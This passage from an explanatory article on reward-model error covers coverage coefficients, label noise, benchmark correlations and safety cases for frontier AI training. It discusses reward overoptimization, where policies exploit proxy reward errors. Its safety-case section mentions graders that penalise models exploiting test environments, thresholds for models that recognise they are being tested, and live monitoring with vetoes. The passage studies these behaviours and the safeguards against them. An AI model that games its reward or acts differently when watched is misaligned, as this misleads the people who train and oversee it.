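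$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

The method estimates the weights by regression on a small set of scored responses. It also works for some rewards that are not weighted sums of the old ones. For those, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate how much of the new reward's variation on fresh responses is explained by the old policies. They call this number coverage, which is unrelated to $C(\pi)$. They held out 50 rewards in turn, of which 23 had high coverage and 27 had low coverage. For 3 of the high-coverage rewards and 15 of the low-coverage ones, the preview recovered less than half of the reward gain from real training and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was.

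A developer could use such a preview to estimate $C(\hat\pi)$ and abandon a run that would stray too far. The developer would still need to check the final policy, because most of the language experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures that the scored responses miss.

### What comparison labels reveal about the error

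Tang and colleagues note that the squared error against the true reward is typically not observable from comparison labels. Suppose the judges prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts $q$. Let $y$ be 1 if a judge chooses the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big]=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The average squared gap between a reward model's predictions and the judges' labels combines the model's error with noise in the judges' choices. In the refund case, judges prefer asking to refusing 62% of the time. A reward model that predicts 72% has an average squared gap of about 0.245, but so does a perfect reward model for judges who split 57 to 43. In most language data, each pair of responses occurs only once and has a single label, so we can't tell the two cases apart.

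Grouping pairs by their predicted probability helps only partly. If judges choose the first response in 70% of the pairs for which the reward model predicts 70%, the model is right on average for those pairs. But the true probability could be 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest, which would make every prediction wrong by 20 percentage points.

Having two independent judges label each pair solves this problem. If their choices are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the product $(q-y_1)(q-y_2)$ has an average of exactly $(q-p)^2$, because their noise cancels. But confirming a small error this way takes many labels. The refund policy that asks for evidence 95% of the time met a regret limit of 0.1 only if the root-mean-square reward error was at most 0.047. With rewards between 0 and 1, this corresponds to an error of about 1.3 percentage points in the predicted choice probabilities under the Bradley-Terry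 model. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take two labels on each of roughly 6 million pairs, even for a perfect reward model. Halving the error to be confirmed multiplies the number of pairs by sixteen.

By contrast, the earlier formula for a finite list of reward functions guarantees the same accuracy with about 235,000 training comparisons, if its logarithmic term is 20. It requires far fewer labels because the developer, instead of testing the trained model, assumes that the list contains the true reward and that training finds the best fit.

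Even 6 million pairs would measure only how well the reward model predicts the judges. To learn about $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, the developer needs cases where someone can find the right answer without relying on the judges. If the shop audits the receipts for about 600 random requests and finds none that the judges got wrong, the judges' error rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. This works for forged receipts, but there may be no independent way to check a judgement about style.

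The developer could also skip the reward model and have people rate the finished policy's responses. If the ratings lie between 0 and 1 and average to the true reward, about 18,000 responses, each to a different prompt, are enough to estimate the true return to within 0.01. This method requires no coverage coefficient, but it has to be repeated for every new policy, and it misses rare disasters because a small sample misses rare responses.

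### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers more often report a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response the judge prefers in held-out comparisons. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, and an error on a rare response hardly affects it. The refund model that overrates paying without checking loses 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, and detecting that loss would take about 4 million random comparisons.

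New comparisons between the optimised policy's responses and the reference policy's would expose such an error much faster. About 85 are enough to reject the refund model that gives paying without checking a score of 1.1, whereas rejecting it with random comparisons from the original data takes 43,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the basic pattern in experiments where a large "gold" reward model supplied the labels in place of people. The researchers treated its score as the true reward, which they could therefore measure. They fitted smaller proxy models to the labels and optimised against them with best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. The proxy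 model's held-out accuracy stayed the same throughout, as in the best-of-N test on school mathematics.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies. The more recent paper points out that later work often takes the reward model as given, without examining how much divergence its preference data can support. A coverage bound is meant to determine that amount.

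Newer studies compare many reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. One group of questions has several right answers, and its score also depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones.

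Malik and colleagues report that accuracy on the benchmark correlates strongly with the results of best-of-N sampling. Accuracy is less informative about the results of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Among eight strong reward models from the same family as the policy, accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the average scores of the trained policies ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The least accurate of the eight produced the best policy. A reward model from a different family could produce a significantly worse policy, even if it had a high benchmark score.

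Accuracy may predict best-of-N results better because that method limits the coverage coefficient, but the study did not measure coverage coefficients.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether benchmarks for individual users' preferences rank reward models in the same order as the policies they produce. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship, were low:

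| Benchmark | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark did better than the other two on every measure in the study, but the evidence is limited. All the rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study ranked six reward models. With six models, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

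*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before they choose a response. The accuracy of their choices alone was a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance. A score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. A reward model that picks the better response for a bad reason may fail when the optimiser produces responses where that reason favours the worse one. Checking reasons could therefore reveal errors that the comparisons don't show. But a correlation across reward models doesn't bound the regret from any one of them.

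These studies support the theory that a good average fit does not ensure a small regret, but they also show that worst-case bounds are poor forecasts. A difference of 13 percentage points in reward model accuracy changed the PPO results by only about one point, far less than the worst case allows. To choose between reward models, developers should train policies with them and compare the results. But benchmark averages can hide rare, severe failures, so the small spread in PPO scores is no evidence that the worst case is harmless.

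### What a safety case could include

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

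The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply to training, not deployment. Developers would check training datasets with AI agents and by hand, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They would set thresholds for blocking a run if a model too often recognises it is being tested. They would also monitor agents live and keep unalterable transcripts.

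IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the operational part of OpenAI's proposed safety principles. Each of several senior reviewers could veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers could also trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate data or score other models. This tracing matters for learned rewards because a reward model fitted to such scores could reproduce their errors.

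None of these measures limits regret. The dataset reviews and grader adjustments try to reduce the reward error, and live monitoring is there for when the other safeguards fail. A developer could add the following evidence about a learned reward now:

- the source of the labels, their number, and the policies that produced the responses
- the predicted returns of the trained policy and the comparator, with the number of test prompts
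- an estimate of the coverage coefficient at each checkpoint, and any limit on the ratios behind it
- fresh human comparisons between the trained policy's responses and the reference policy's
- the assumed limit on reward error, with the reasons for believing it

OpenAI's condition that the documentation should come before a run continues suits the coverage coefficient, because the coefficient changes during training. Suppose the shop believes that the total reward error is at most 0.01 and wants its policy to do at most 0.1 worse than always asking for evidence. If the trained policy's predicted return is no lower than the comparator's, the bound holds as long as $C(\hat\pi)$ is below about 99, so the shop could pause training when the coefficient reaches that value. With an error of 0.05, the threshold falls to 2.9. Reviewers with a veto would therefore have to concentrate on the error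 limit, which is the hardest number in the file to verify. For a large language model under an ordinary KL penalty, the developer might have to state in the file that no useful bound is available.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The proposal does not specify how this would be enforced. It would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published values for this measure come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. An auditor would have the same difficulty checking a coverage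 coefficient, which requires the response probabilities of both the trained policy and the policies that produced the data.
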